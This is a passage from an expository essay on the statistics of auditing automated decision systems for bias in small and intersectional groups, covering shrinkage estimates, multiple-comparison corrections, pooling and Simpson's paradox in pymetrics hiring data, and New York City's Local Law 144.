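| Positive cases in the small group | Gap detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 52% |
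| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

Each percentage comes from about 60 simulated groups, so it could easily be off by several points. The groups also contained negative cases, which don't help estimate this error rate, so a real audit would need more people than the table suggests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a pass with five positive cases multiplies the odds that the gap exists by 0.91/0.95, or 0.96, which is almost no evidence against it. A pass with 120 positive cases multiplies those odds by about 0.05.

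### Why the largest gap is usually exaggerated

Small groups can also make a fair system look very unfair. Auditors who compare many groups often summarise the results by the largest gap, and Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this gap is biased upward. The four-fifths rule has the same problem, because chance tends to raise the highest observed rate and lower the lowest.

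Suppose a tool selects all kinds of applicants at a true rate of 50%, and 800 people apply. If the auditor divides them into 400 women and 400 men, the observed gap will average about 3 points. If the auditor divides the same people into 20 intersecting groups of 40, the highest rate will average about 65% and the lowest about 35%, a gap of 30 points. A reader could easily conclude that the tool is fair to women and men overall but very unfair to particular combinations, even though its true selection rate is the same for every group.

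Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in every summary they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, they derive its exact size:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance.

The auditor can therefore subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance. In 20 cells of 40 people with rates near 50%, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/40, or 62.5 in squared percentage points. If the observed variance is 87.5, the estimated true variance is 25, so the true rates typically differ from their average by about 5 points, compared with more than 9 for the observed rates. The corrected figure is still rough, because a tool with the same true rate in every cell would produce an observed variance at least this large about 11% of the time.

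Auditors often measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result. Lum and colleagues warn that resampling adds noise to what is already in the data, so the resulting intervals centre on an inflated value. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the noise from both sources. On a census dataset, the usual summaries indicated significant disparities in a model's performance, but the corrected one did not. This does not show that the model performed equally well for every group.

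In Adu Bonsu's audit, heart patients aged 80 and over scored highest on an index of model disagreement and death rates, but the group was too small for adequate power. Groups' rankings on this index had a correlation of only 0.03 with the size of the models' disagreements in a separate part of the data. An auditor who finds an alarming gap in one of many small groups should therefore collect new data on that group before estimating the gap's size.

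### Leaving groups out, merging them or collecting more data

The simplest way to handle a small group is to leave it out, as New York City allows for groups below 2% of the data. This prevents false alarms about the group, but it also prevents any other finding about it. If an auditor excludes groups, the report should list them with their sizes and call them unresolved, so that readers don't assume a clean result covers them.

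Merging small groups raises statistical power when the tool treats them similarly, but can lower it when the tool treats them differently. Suppose a tool selects 50% of most applicants, and there are three groups of 20 people. If it selects 35% of each group, an exact test of a single group detects the gap about 25% of the time, and a test of all 60 people together detects it about 55% of the time. But if it selects 20% of one group and 50% of the other two, a test of the group selected at 20% detects the gap 80% of the time, while the merged test detects it only about 25% of the time. The auditor should decide which groups to merge before seeing the results, and should merge groups that the tool is likely to treat similarly. An "other" category is usually a poor basis for merging because its groups have little in common besides being small.

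Collecting more data avoids these compromises but can be slow. To detect a 10-point shortfall from a 50% selection rate with 80% power, an auditor needs about 194 people in the group, even if the rate for everyone else is known exactly. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, about 9,700 people have to apply. An auditor with query access can instead write hundreds of matched cases, even for a group with only six real applicants, but these measure only the effect of the signal the auditor varies.

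### Borrowing strength from other groups

An auditor can also estimate a small group's rate partly from the results of other groups. Hierarchical models do this by assuming that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution. They produce a compromise between a group's own result and the overall average, an effect called shrinkage. Kline and colleagues used the same idea to steady their estimates for individual employers. In its simplest form,

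estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), with w = T/(T + S),

where T is the true variance between groups and S is the group's sampling variance.

Take the 40 Black women from the first table, of whom the tool selected 12, and suppose they are one of the 20 cells in the variance example. The average rate is 50%, T is 25 and S is 62.5. The weight w is then 25/87.5, or 0.29, and the estimate is

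50 + 0.29 × (30 − 50) ≈ 44%.

The estimated shortfall drops from 20 points to 6. With 400 people in the cell and the same observed rate, S would be 6.25, w would be 0.8, and the estimate would be 34%.

Shrinkage reduces the typical error across the 20 cells from about 8 points to 4, because most extreme results in cells this small are largely noise. But if the tool actually selects only 30% of Black women, the shrunken estimate will average 44%, with a typical error of 14 points instead of 7. The 95% interval runs from 16% to 44% around the unadjusted estimate and from 36% to 53% around the shrunken one, so the auditor would report a problem using the unadjusted estimate but not using the shrunken one.

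The result also depends on the value towards which the auditor shrinks the estimate. Herlihy and colleagues use structured regression, which predicts each group's result from the effects of attributes such as race, sex and age and their interactions. The method penalises large effects, so a small group's estimate relies mainly on patterns shared with related groups. For example, if a tool selects few older women of any race, the shared pattern might predict a rate of 40% for older Black women. An observed rate of 30% would then shrink to 37% instead of 44%.

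The model needs interaction terms. With only race and sex effects, it would estimate 50% for Black women in the first table, because neither attribute makes a difference on average. Herlihy and colleagues include every interaction, so their estimates can approach the observed rates as the data grow.

On two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, their method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. But accuracy was measured by mean squared error, which can be low even when a method badly underestimates an unusual problem in one group.

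Shrinkage is especially risky when it is used to clear a system. Suppose the true rates in other groups appear to vary with a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the tolerance is 5. The model will then give a probability of about 99% that a group is within the tolerance, even if nobody from that group has applied. The verdict would depend entirely on assuming that the group resembles the others, which is what the audit was supposed to test. Adu Bonsu more cautiously suggests shrinkage as an interim adjustment for groups that need further investigation. Auditors should report the shrunken and unadjusted estimates side by side, and clear a group only if its own data are sufficient.

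### Whether small groups require a different definition of fairness

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that intersectionality strains the usual definitions of fairness as well as the estimates. Those definitions require a model's performance to be roughly equal for every group:

|m(G) − m(all)| < ε for every group G,

where m is a measure such as accuracy and ε is a small tolerance. As the groups shrink, the observed value of m(G) stops being meaningful. In a group of one person, accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, so even an excellent model will appear to violate the definition.

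They propose that a better measure should hold every group to at least the same standard, apply one idea of fairness consistently, and not reward companies for collecting less data or making deliberate errors. They criticise a proposal by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. With a limit of 0.01 on this weighted gap, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. The weighting also discourages data collection. If accuracy is 70 points lower for a group, raising its share of the data from 1% to 20% raises the weighted gap from 0.007 to 0.14.

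Their own remedy asks whether the model performs well enough for every group, not whether it performs equally well. The "optimist's" test presumes that accuracy is at least some level c for every group, and the "pessimist's" test requires the data to show it. For each group, the auditor calculates

accuracy ± 1.64 × standard error.

An optimist accepts a standard unless the data rule it out for at least one group, so the highest standard they accept is the lowest upper confidence limit among the groups. A pessimist requires the data to confirm the standard for every group, which limits them to the lowest lower limit. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of a group of 1,000 people and 70% of a group of 20. The optimist accepts a standard of up to 87%, while the pessimist can confirm only 53%. Reporting both figures makes the lack of data on the smaller group obvious.

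One objection to setting a minimum for each group is that it permits large inequalities. With a minimum accuracy of 70%, a model that is 71% accurate for Black women and 99% accurate for white men would pass. A minimum is also hard to define for hiring, where no particular selection rate is obviously high enough and discrimination law compares groups with one another.

Changing the definition also does not solve the statistical problem. The standard error of the 20 people's accuracy is about 10 points whether the auditor compares it with a fixed minimum or with another group's accuracy. The significance test accounts for this uncertainty, and an auditor can combine it with a tolerance for inequality as easily as with a fixed minimum.

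Ferrara and colleagues object that the proposal by Himmelreich and colleagues relies on the normal approximation even for small groups. For six Native American men in the COMPAS data, Himmelreich and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94% across three models, with a lower limit of 79%. Even if a model were correct for all six, an exact calculation would give a lower limit of only 61%. The pessimist's test is supposed to be cautious, but with the normal approximation it can give false reassurance about the smallest groups.

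Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test may discourage data collection, since a company can pass it by keeping its samples small. When they trained models on increasing shares of 18 public datasets, the optimist's figure generally rose, which they take as evidence against this concern. But they also used the extra data for training, which can improve a model. In a third-party audit, the system is already fixed, so more test data only narrow the interval, and the optimist's figure will tend to fall.

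The pessimist's test has the opposite problem. If an audit covers thousands of cells, some will contain almost nobody, and the model will fail the test because of them. Himmelreich and colleagues offer both tests as illustrations and leave open how to handle many overlapping groups.

Their requirement of an equal standard is worth keeping without the new definition. An auditor can apply the same tolerance to every group and call a group unresolved when its data are insufficient. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also recommends calling such groups unresolved, and suggests that auditors who suspect harm in one examine how the system makes decisions, which features it uses and what its operators have documented. For example, if a hiring tool penalises gaps in employment, an auditor can question whether that penalty is justified for mothers returning to work, even if only four have applied.

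## Correcting for many comparisons

The more cells an auditor tests, the more likely chance alone is to produce an apparent problem. Suppose an auditor tests a fair system in 20 cells, using independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of showing no problem, so the chance that all 20 show none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the other 64% of audits, the auditor reports at least one false alarm. An auditor who tested each of the 1,746 positions in the pymetrics records separately would expect about 87 false alarms even if every position were fair.

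Drug trials face the same problem when they measure several effects of one drug. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, have a 22% chance of producing at least one false success.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence in each cell, but this also makes real problems harder to detect.

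### Three procedures on one list of p-values

Suppose an audit of ten cells produces the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Each procedure compares them with different limits.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
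| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, the auditor would flag the six cells with p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni procedure divides 5% by the number of tests, here 10, and flags every cell with a p-value at or below the result, 0.005. Only one cell qualifies. The procedure limits the familywise error rate, the probability of raising any false alarm, to 5%. It works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 10 × 0.5%. This holds however much the cells overlap.

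Holm's procedure starts with the same limit but relaxes it after each flag. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. This flags two cells. The procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Suppose eight of the ten cells are sound. Before reaching the first sound cell, the auditor has flagged at most the two faulty ones, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/8. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the eight sound cells to have a p-value that small, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's procedure flags every cell that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so an auditor who wants this guarantee has little reason to use Bonferroni for flagging.

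The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a limit for each cell's p-value by multiplying 5% by the cell's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, then flags that cell and every cell above it. Here that is the fifth p-value, 0.024, which is within its limit of 0.025, so the auditor flags five cells. These include the fourth, although its p-value is slightly over its limit.

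This procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cells that are false alarms, to 5%. Kline and colleagues limited the same quantity when they identified 23 discriminating employers. If every cell is sound, any flag is false, so the chance of raising one is still at most 5%. The procedure allows a few false alarms among many correct flags when many cells are faulty. The limit holds on average over many audits, and it is guaranteed only when the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way.

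### What correction costs

Suppose each cell has enough data to detect a gap of a given size 80% of the time in a single test at the 5% level. The table shows what happens under a Bonferroni correction.

| Number of tests | Power in each cell | Data needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 × |
| 5 | 59% | 1.5 × |
| 20 | 41% | 1.9 × |
| 100 | 25% | 2.4 × |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.1 × |

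After correction for 20 tests, an estimate has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant. For the hiring tool with selection rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor would need about 730 people per group instead of 385. If the auditor corrects without collecting more data, a clean result in a cell multiplies the odds of a gap there by 0.59 instead of 0.21, so it provides much less reassurance.

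An audited company can exploit this. Suppose an audit covers four cells, one of which has the gap. With a correction for four tests, the system passes in all four cells about 37% of the time. If the company persuades the auditor to add 16 cells in which nobody suspects a problem, the chance of a clean audit rises to 56%, and the audit may even look more thorough. Adding cells can also make the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure miss gaps. If the audit in the first table had included ten more cells, all with p-values above 0.5, the procedure would have flagged one cell instead of five.

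The auditor can prevent this by correcting only within the group of cells that bear on the audit's main claim. The FDA's guidance likewise sorts the outcomes of a drug trial into primary, secondary and exploratory families. The auditor can also vary the significance threshold between tests. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, under many changes to those answers. Because problems may be more common under some kinds of change than others, it uses a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that weights each test by its group.

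An audit can find nothing even without correcting for many comparisons. Adu Bonsu classified none of 158 patient groups as high priority, either before or after correcting for the number of groups. Most of the groups had too few patients for adequate power, and Adu Bonsu warns against treating the result as evidence that no meaningful disagreement exists.

### When to correct, and when to screen first

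Correction protects the audited company from false accusations, but it makes real faults more likely to be missed, which harms people in the faulty cells. It is appropriate when a flag amounts to an accusation, for example when a newspaper tests 20 lenders and names those with significant gaps. When a company presents the absence of flags as evidence of fairness, the people in those cells need protection more than the company does, and correction is inappropriate.

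The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit considered this question in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), in which workers over 50 challenged a round of about 100 dismissals. Comparing everyone over 40 with younger workers would have hidden the disparity, because the company had favoured those in their forties. The workers' statistician instead examined several groups, including those over 45, 50 and 55. According to Schachtman Law, the trial court excluded this analysis partly because it lacked a Bonferroni correction. The appeals court vacated the exclusion, and the law firm Ogletree reports that the court thought the omission might affect only the weight of the evidence. That seems right, since these age groups consist largely of the same people and the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for overlap.

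An auditor who can collect more data can avoid both many false alarms and low power by screening every cell without correction, then retesting the suspicious ones on fresh data. Suppose one of 20 cells has the gap, and the auditor keeps every cell with a p-value below 0.20. This screening keeps the faulty cell 94% of the time, along with about four sound ones. The auditor then collects new data on each remaining cell, twice as much as in the screening, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of cells remaining. This finds the fault about 86% of the time. Spreading the same total amount of data evenly over all 20 cells and correcting once would find it about 65% of the time.

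The second test has to exclude the screening data, because the chance variation that helped a cell reach the second stage also exaggerates its gap. The method therefore doesn't suit auditors with a fixed set of records. Splitting the original data in half for the two stages would find the fault only a little over 20% of the time, compared with 41% for a single corrected test. These auditors would do better to test all the records together and call suspicious cells unresolved until more people have applied.

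Tang and colleagues used simulated audits to compare a test designed to certify violations with a more sensitive screening test, applying Benjamini-Hochberg to each. They divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance. At one size of violation, the screening test found 58% of the groups over the tolerance, while the certifying test found 19%. On average, 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the certifying test's. When all 26 groups were exactly at the tolerance, the screening test flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits. An auditor should therefore treat its flags as leads for a second test and not publish them as findings.

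Flags can also fail to recur after correction. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 open language models to rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on personality and mental health questionnaires. It tested 738 pairs of identity labels for interactions, meaning effects beyond the sum of the labels' separate effects. To limit the chance of even one false alarm, it simulated 2,000 datasets without interactions and recorded the largest test statistic in each. It flagged a pair in the real data only if the pair's statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. Unlike Bonferroni, this method accounts for overlap between pairs.

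The audit flagged an average of 22 cells per model on the questionnaires' overall scores. When it was repeated for five models on a fresh sample half the size, only about half of all flagged cells reappeared. Some of the others may have been false alarms, but the smaller sample also had less power. An auditor should therefore plan the size of a confirmation sample as carefully as that of the original.

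The same audit shows the value of collecting data where there is reason for concern. Rahul and colleagues left 47 combinations of caste and class untested because each had fewer than 50 people. They then ran a test that changed only two labels in each description, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than in a comparison where they expected none.

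### Testing everything at once, or in a fixed order

An auditor can begin with one overall test and examine individual cells only if that test is significant. A simple overall test is to square each cell's z-score and add up the results. For 20 independent cells in a fair system, the total averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 5% of the time.

The overall test works well when many cells each have a small gap. If every cell has a gap that its own uncorrected test would detect only 17% of the time, as in the 50-person audit, the overall test detects a problem 78% of the time, while Bonferroni flags at least one cell only 36% of the time. But if only one cell is faulty, with a gap that its own test would detect 80% of the time, the overall test detects it about 31% of the time and Bonferroni 41%. The other 19 cells add noise that can hide the fault, so a clean overall result doesn't show that every cell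 is free of faults.

A significant overall test doesn't remove the need for correction either. If one cell has an obvious fault, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected tests of the 19 sound cells will then produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time.

The auditor can instead rank the cells by importance in advance and test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that is not significant. This also limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, because a false alarm can occur only if the first sound cell on the list tests significant. The top cell keeps its 80% power. If the top two cells both have the gap, the auditor flags the second 64% of the time, since both tests have to succeed. But if the top cell is sound, the auditor will stop there 95% of the time and never test the others. This method suits an audit prompted by specific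 complaints, provided the report lists the remaining cells as untested.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) develop methods for flagging groups that fare badly and certifying groups that fare well. They define a group's disparity as its average on some measure, such as the error rate, minus a target, such as the overall average.

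To certify groups, the auditor needs an upper bound on each group's disparity. The auditor bootstraps the audit data and, in each resampled dataset, records the largest amount by which any group's disparity falls below its original value, after adjusting for group size. Hundreds of these maxima show how far the worst estimate among all the groups is likely to be off. If t is the value that 95% of these maxima do not exceed, then for groups above a minimum size,

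upper bound = observed disparity + t × σ/√(group's share of the data),

where σ is the standard deviation of the measure. Smaller groups get wider margins. If the bound is below the tolerance, the auditor certifies the group.

Because t comes from the largest error across all groups, there is about a 95% chance in large samples that every bound is correct. A reader can therefore look up any group the audit covered, even one chosen because its result looked good, without weakening the guarantee.

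For flags, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each group and apply Benjamini-Hochberg. They use this weaker protection because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate, which is a sensible priority when people will rely on a clean result. They prove that the procedure works for overlapping groups when the sample is large, the target is known, and the measure is a yes-or-no outcome. A group that receives neither a flag nor a certificate is unresolved.

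A related method of issuing certificates was tested on artificial data, where the groups that met the standard were known. In one experiment, the method certified 14.5% of the qualifying groups with 100 observations and 71% with 1,600. The chance of issuing any false certificate was supposed to be at most 10%, but in another experiment it was between 14.5% and 17% with 400 observations or fewer, and fell below 10% only with 1,600. An auditor with a small sample should therefore check the method by simulation before issuing certificates.

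### When every cell has to pass

No correction is necessary when the auditor presumes an excessive gap and wants to show that the whole system is within tolerance, provided that every cell must pass. Suppose the system passes only if all 20 cells pass their own non-inferiority tests at the 5% level. If even one cell has an excessive gap, the auditor can clear the system only by wrongly clearing that cell, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many cells there are. The FDA treats drug trials the same way when a drug has to succeed on every one of several "co-primary" outcomes.

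Even a sound system will rarely pass every test. If each test has 80% power and the cells are independent, a sound system passes all 20 only 0.8²⁰ of the time, or about 1%. To give it an 80% chance overall, each test needs 98.9% power, which takes about 2.5 times as much data. For a hiring tool with equal selection rates of 50% and a 5-point tolerance, that means about 3,100 people per group in each cell instead of 1,240. A company would now benefit from having fewer cells, so the auditor should not let it remove any.

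The exemption from correction applies only to a single verdict on the whole system. If the auditor publishes a list of cleared cells, each clearance is a separate claim. With 20 independent cells whose gaps are all exactly at the tolerance, the list will contain at least one false clearance 64% of the time. Such a list needs a correction or simultaneous bounds.

Requiring several tests to agree before reporting a problem limits false alarms but makes a real problem easier to miss. Adu Bonsu's rule, for example, classifies a patient group as high priority only if two separate measures both exceed their thresholds.

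### Choices made after seeing the data

The number of tests in a report can be much smaller than the number the auditor could have run. An auditor who has already seen the data can get the desired verdict by choosing the measure, the tolerance, the groups or when to stop collecting data. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes choosing among measures of fairness from choosing among attributes within one measure, which it considers a form of p-hacking. It shows that such manipulation is possible on real datasets.

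Suppose a system has a fault that each of three measures would detect 80% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one measure would miss the fault in 49% of audits, and a company could publish only that measure. Measures calculated from the same people are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but they can still disagree because they describe different things. When Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a high rate of false positives, meaning people rated high-risk who did not reoffend. When they looked for groups in which high-risk ratings were less often correct, they could flag only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

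The number of disagreements an audit finds also depends on which models it compares. In Adu Bonsu's audit, the two models chosen in advance disagreed by more than a set amount in 9 of the 158 patient groups. When disagreement between any two of five models counted, the number rose to 67. One of the two original models turned out not to meet the audit's standard for overall accuracy. Adu Bonsu kept the standard and reported the failure, and so lost a theoretical guarantee.

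Auditors shouldn't ignore groups they discover in the data, because these can reveal faults that planned comparisons miss. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into 15 groups of similar images. A model that detects enlarged hearts was only 61% accurate in the worst group, compared with at least 80% in all 17 groups defined by recorded information such as age and sex. However, the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and the worst group consisted largely of images the model had labelled positive, so the grouping method may explain some of the difference. Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find groups and the other to test them.

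Auditors can limit after-the-fact choices by registering a dated analysis plan in advance, in a form they can't later alter unnoticed. The plan should specify the cells, measures, tolerances, exclusions, tests, any correction and what counts as a pass. Auditors can still run other analyses, but readers can see which ones were unplanned. The FDA similarly says that analyses chosen after a drug trial has failed may suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results", RAPS reports.

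A company can register a weak audit, with a tiny sample, a generous tolerance or a long list of irrelevant cells, and follow the plan exactly. The plan should therefore state the power in each cell after correction. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement among people who label text, offers a useful rule. It draws a conclusion from a test only if the power to detect a specified effect is at least 80% at the corrected significance level, and otherwise reports just the estimate and its confidence interval. Under that rule, a company that added irrelevant cells would get fewer conclusions rather than more passes.

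## How pooling and missing data hid disparities in hiring audits

An auditor can choose a sensible tolerance, test and correction and still miss a disparity if the records pool different jobs or lack information on many applicants. Both problems have occurred in hiring audits. The applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022 show the effect of pooling jobs, and the audits that New York City requires show how much missing data can matter.

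### One vendor's results, pooled and by position

Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then either recommends an applicant or does not. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to review by hand.

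Researchers at pymetrics had earlier analysed all applications together and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their own data from 156 employers. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

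| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
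| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Black applicants submitted about 40,000 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded.

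Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities. The overall impact ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every occupational category except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across eight positions.

### How a gap disappears in a pool

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two positions:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
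|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Warehouse worker | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67, against white applicants |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each gap is 3.7 standard errors, so an auditor who tested the positions separately would report both. The gaps cancel exactly when the positions are pooled. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

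Pooling can also hide gaps that run in the same direction, if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one position, and 40% and 30% for a more selective position. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both. If 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants choose the less selective position, the pooled rate is 48% for each group. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every part of the data vanishes or reverses in the total. Pooling can also produce a false alarm, because a gap can appear in the pooled rates even when both groups are recommended at the same rate within every position.

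In the pymetrics data, pooling probably hid the disparities mainly through dilution. Few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so little offset the gaps against Black applicants. But those gaps were concentrated in 82 positions that received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The shortfall of 11,513 recommendations amounts to 29 percentage points in those positions, but only about 7 points across all applications from Black applicants. White applicants were recommended 58.3% of the time, so a gap of about 7 points gives a ratio of 0.87, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The 29-point figure is probably somewhat too high, since chance helped widen the gaps in some of the flagged positions.

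### How strong the pymetrics evidence is

The 60% of applicants whose race is unknown outnumber those who identified as Black by 17 to one, so in principle they could change the pooled result completely. The findings also cover only employers that let pymetrics ask about race. These employers may be more careful about discrimination than the others, or more confident of their results.

Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate total adverse impact, partly because they could not test positions with too few applicants of known race. For Black applicants, this left 974 of the 1,746 positions untested. Testing them could only have raised the number of affected positions. Within a tested position, however, including applicants of unknown race could have moved the ratio in either direction.

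Many of the 690 tested positions without a finding should also count as unresolved rather than fair. In the earlier example with 30 applicants in the smaller group, a significance test detected a 15-point gap only 31% of the time, and correcting for hundreds of tests lowers that rate further.

Comparing each group with the most selected one, by contrast, raises false alarms. In a position that treats all four groups alike, Black applicants will have a significantly lower rate than any given other group about 2.5% of the time. They will therefore fall significantly below the highest of the three at most 7.5% of the time, or in about 58 of 772 positions. Bommasani and colleagues found 136 such positions before correction, even though they also required a ratio below 0.8. The choice of benchmark may explain some of these results, but not most.

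The benchmark matters more in their results for combinations of race and sex. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, so a test of sex alone would have found almost no adverse impact against them. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%. Both are higher than the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, probably in part because comparing more groups tends to raise the benchmark. For example, the models recommended white men at the same 58.3% rate as white applicants overall, but the average ratio across positions was 0.92 for white men and 0.96 for white applicants overall.

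The positions are not fully independent because pymetrics used only 555 models for 1,746 positions. One faulty model could produce adverse impact in several positions, so the number of faulty models may be well below 82.

The results show that the pooled figure was poor evidence about any particular job, whatever caused the gaps. They do not show that the employers broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, on final hiring decisions, or on whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. The results also come from one vendor, whose game-based approach may differ from others such as résumé screening.

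### When pooling helps

Pooling is useful because many jobs attract too few applicants to test separately. Suppose each of 20 positions has 100 white applicants, with a true selection rate of 60%, and 30 Black applicants, with a true rate of 55%. A test of one position detects the gap about 7% of the time, while a test of all 20 together detects it 59% of the time.

Pooling also suits some questions better. A city deciding whether to buy a vendor's product may want to know its average effect across many employers. An employer using the product for the first time has no results of its own, so other employers' results may be the best evidence.

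A pooled result gives very little information about any one employer. Suppose a tool selects half of the 20,000 group B applicants in a pool, including half of the 100 who applied to one employer. If the tool had rejected all 100, group B's pooled selection rate would have fallen from 50% to 49.75%. That employer could publish a pooled ratio close to 1 while selecting nobody from group B.

A stratified test, such as the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, gives an auditor much of the power of pooling without mixing unlike jobs. It compares the groups within each position and then adds up the differences. In the Simpson's paradox example, the tool recommended 196 of the 260 applicants for the less selective position. At that rate it would have recommended about 45 of the 60 Black applicants, but it recommended 36. For the more selective position, it recommended 332 of 840 applicants. At that rate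 it would have recommended about 16 of the 40 Black applicants, but it recommended 12. The total shortfall is 13 people, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the stratified test gives a z of 3.1, while the pooled test gives zero.

Opposite gaps still cancel in a stratified test. To detect them, the auditor can use the overall test from the previous section, which squares each position's z-score before adding them. For the analyst and warehouse positions, the total is about 27, while a fair tool's total would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. The auditor can run both tests to look for small gaps in the same direction and larger gaps in different directions. If either result is significant, the auditor can look for the positions responsible.

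Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, which is a good default where the data allow it. A stratified test can cover positions that are too small to assess separately. Combining positions is most justified when they share one model and one cut-off score, because the same rule produced all the decisions.

Auditors also need to link records across employers to detect some harms. Because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, an applicant rejected by one model may also do badly with others. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than independent decisions would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before fewer than one in 1,000 was rejected by all of them. If decisions were independent, 10 positions would have been enough. Each position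 could still pass its own audit. The fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 firms showed no such pattern.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to assess candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

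The auditor has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law doesn't require them to act on any result, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

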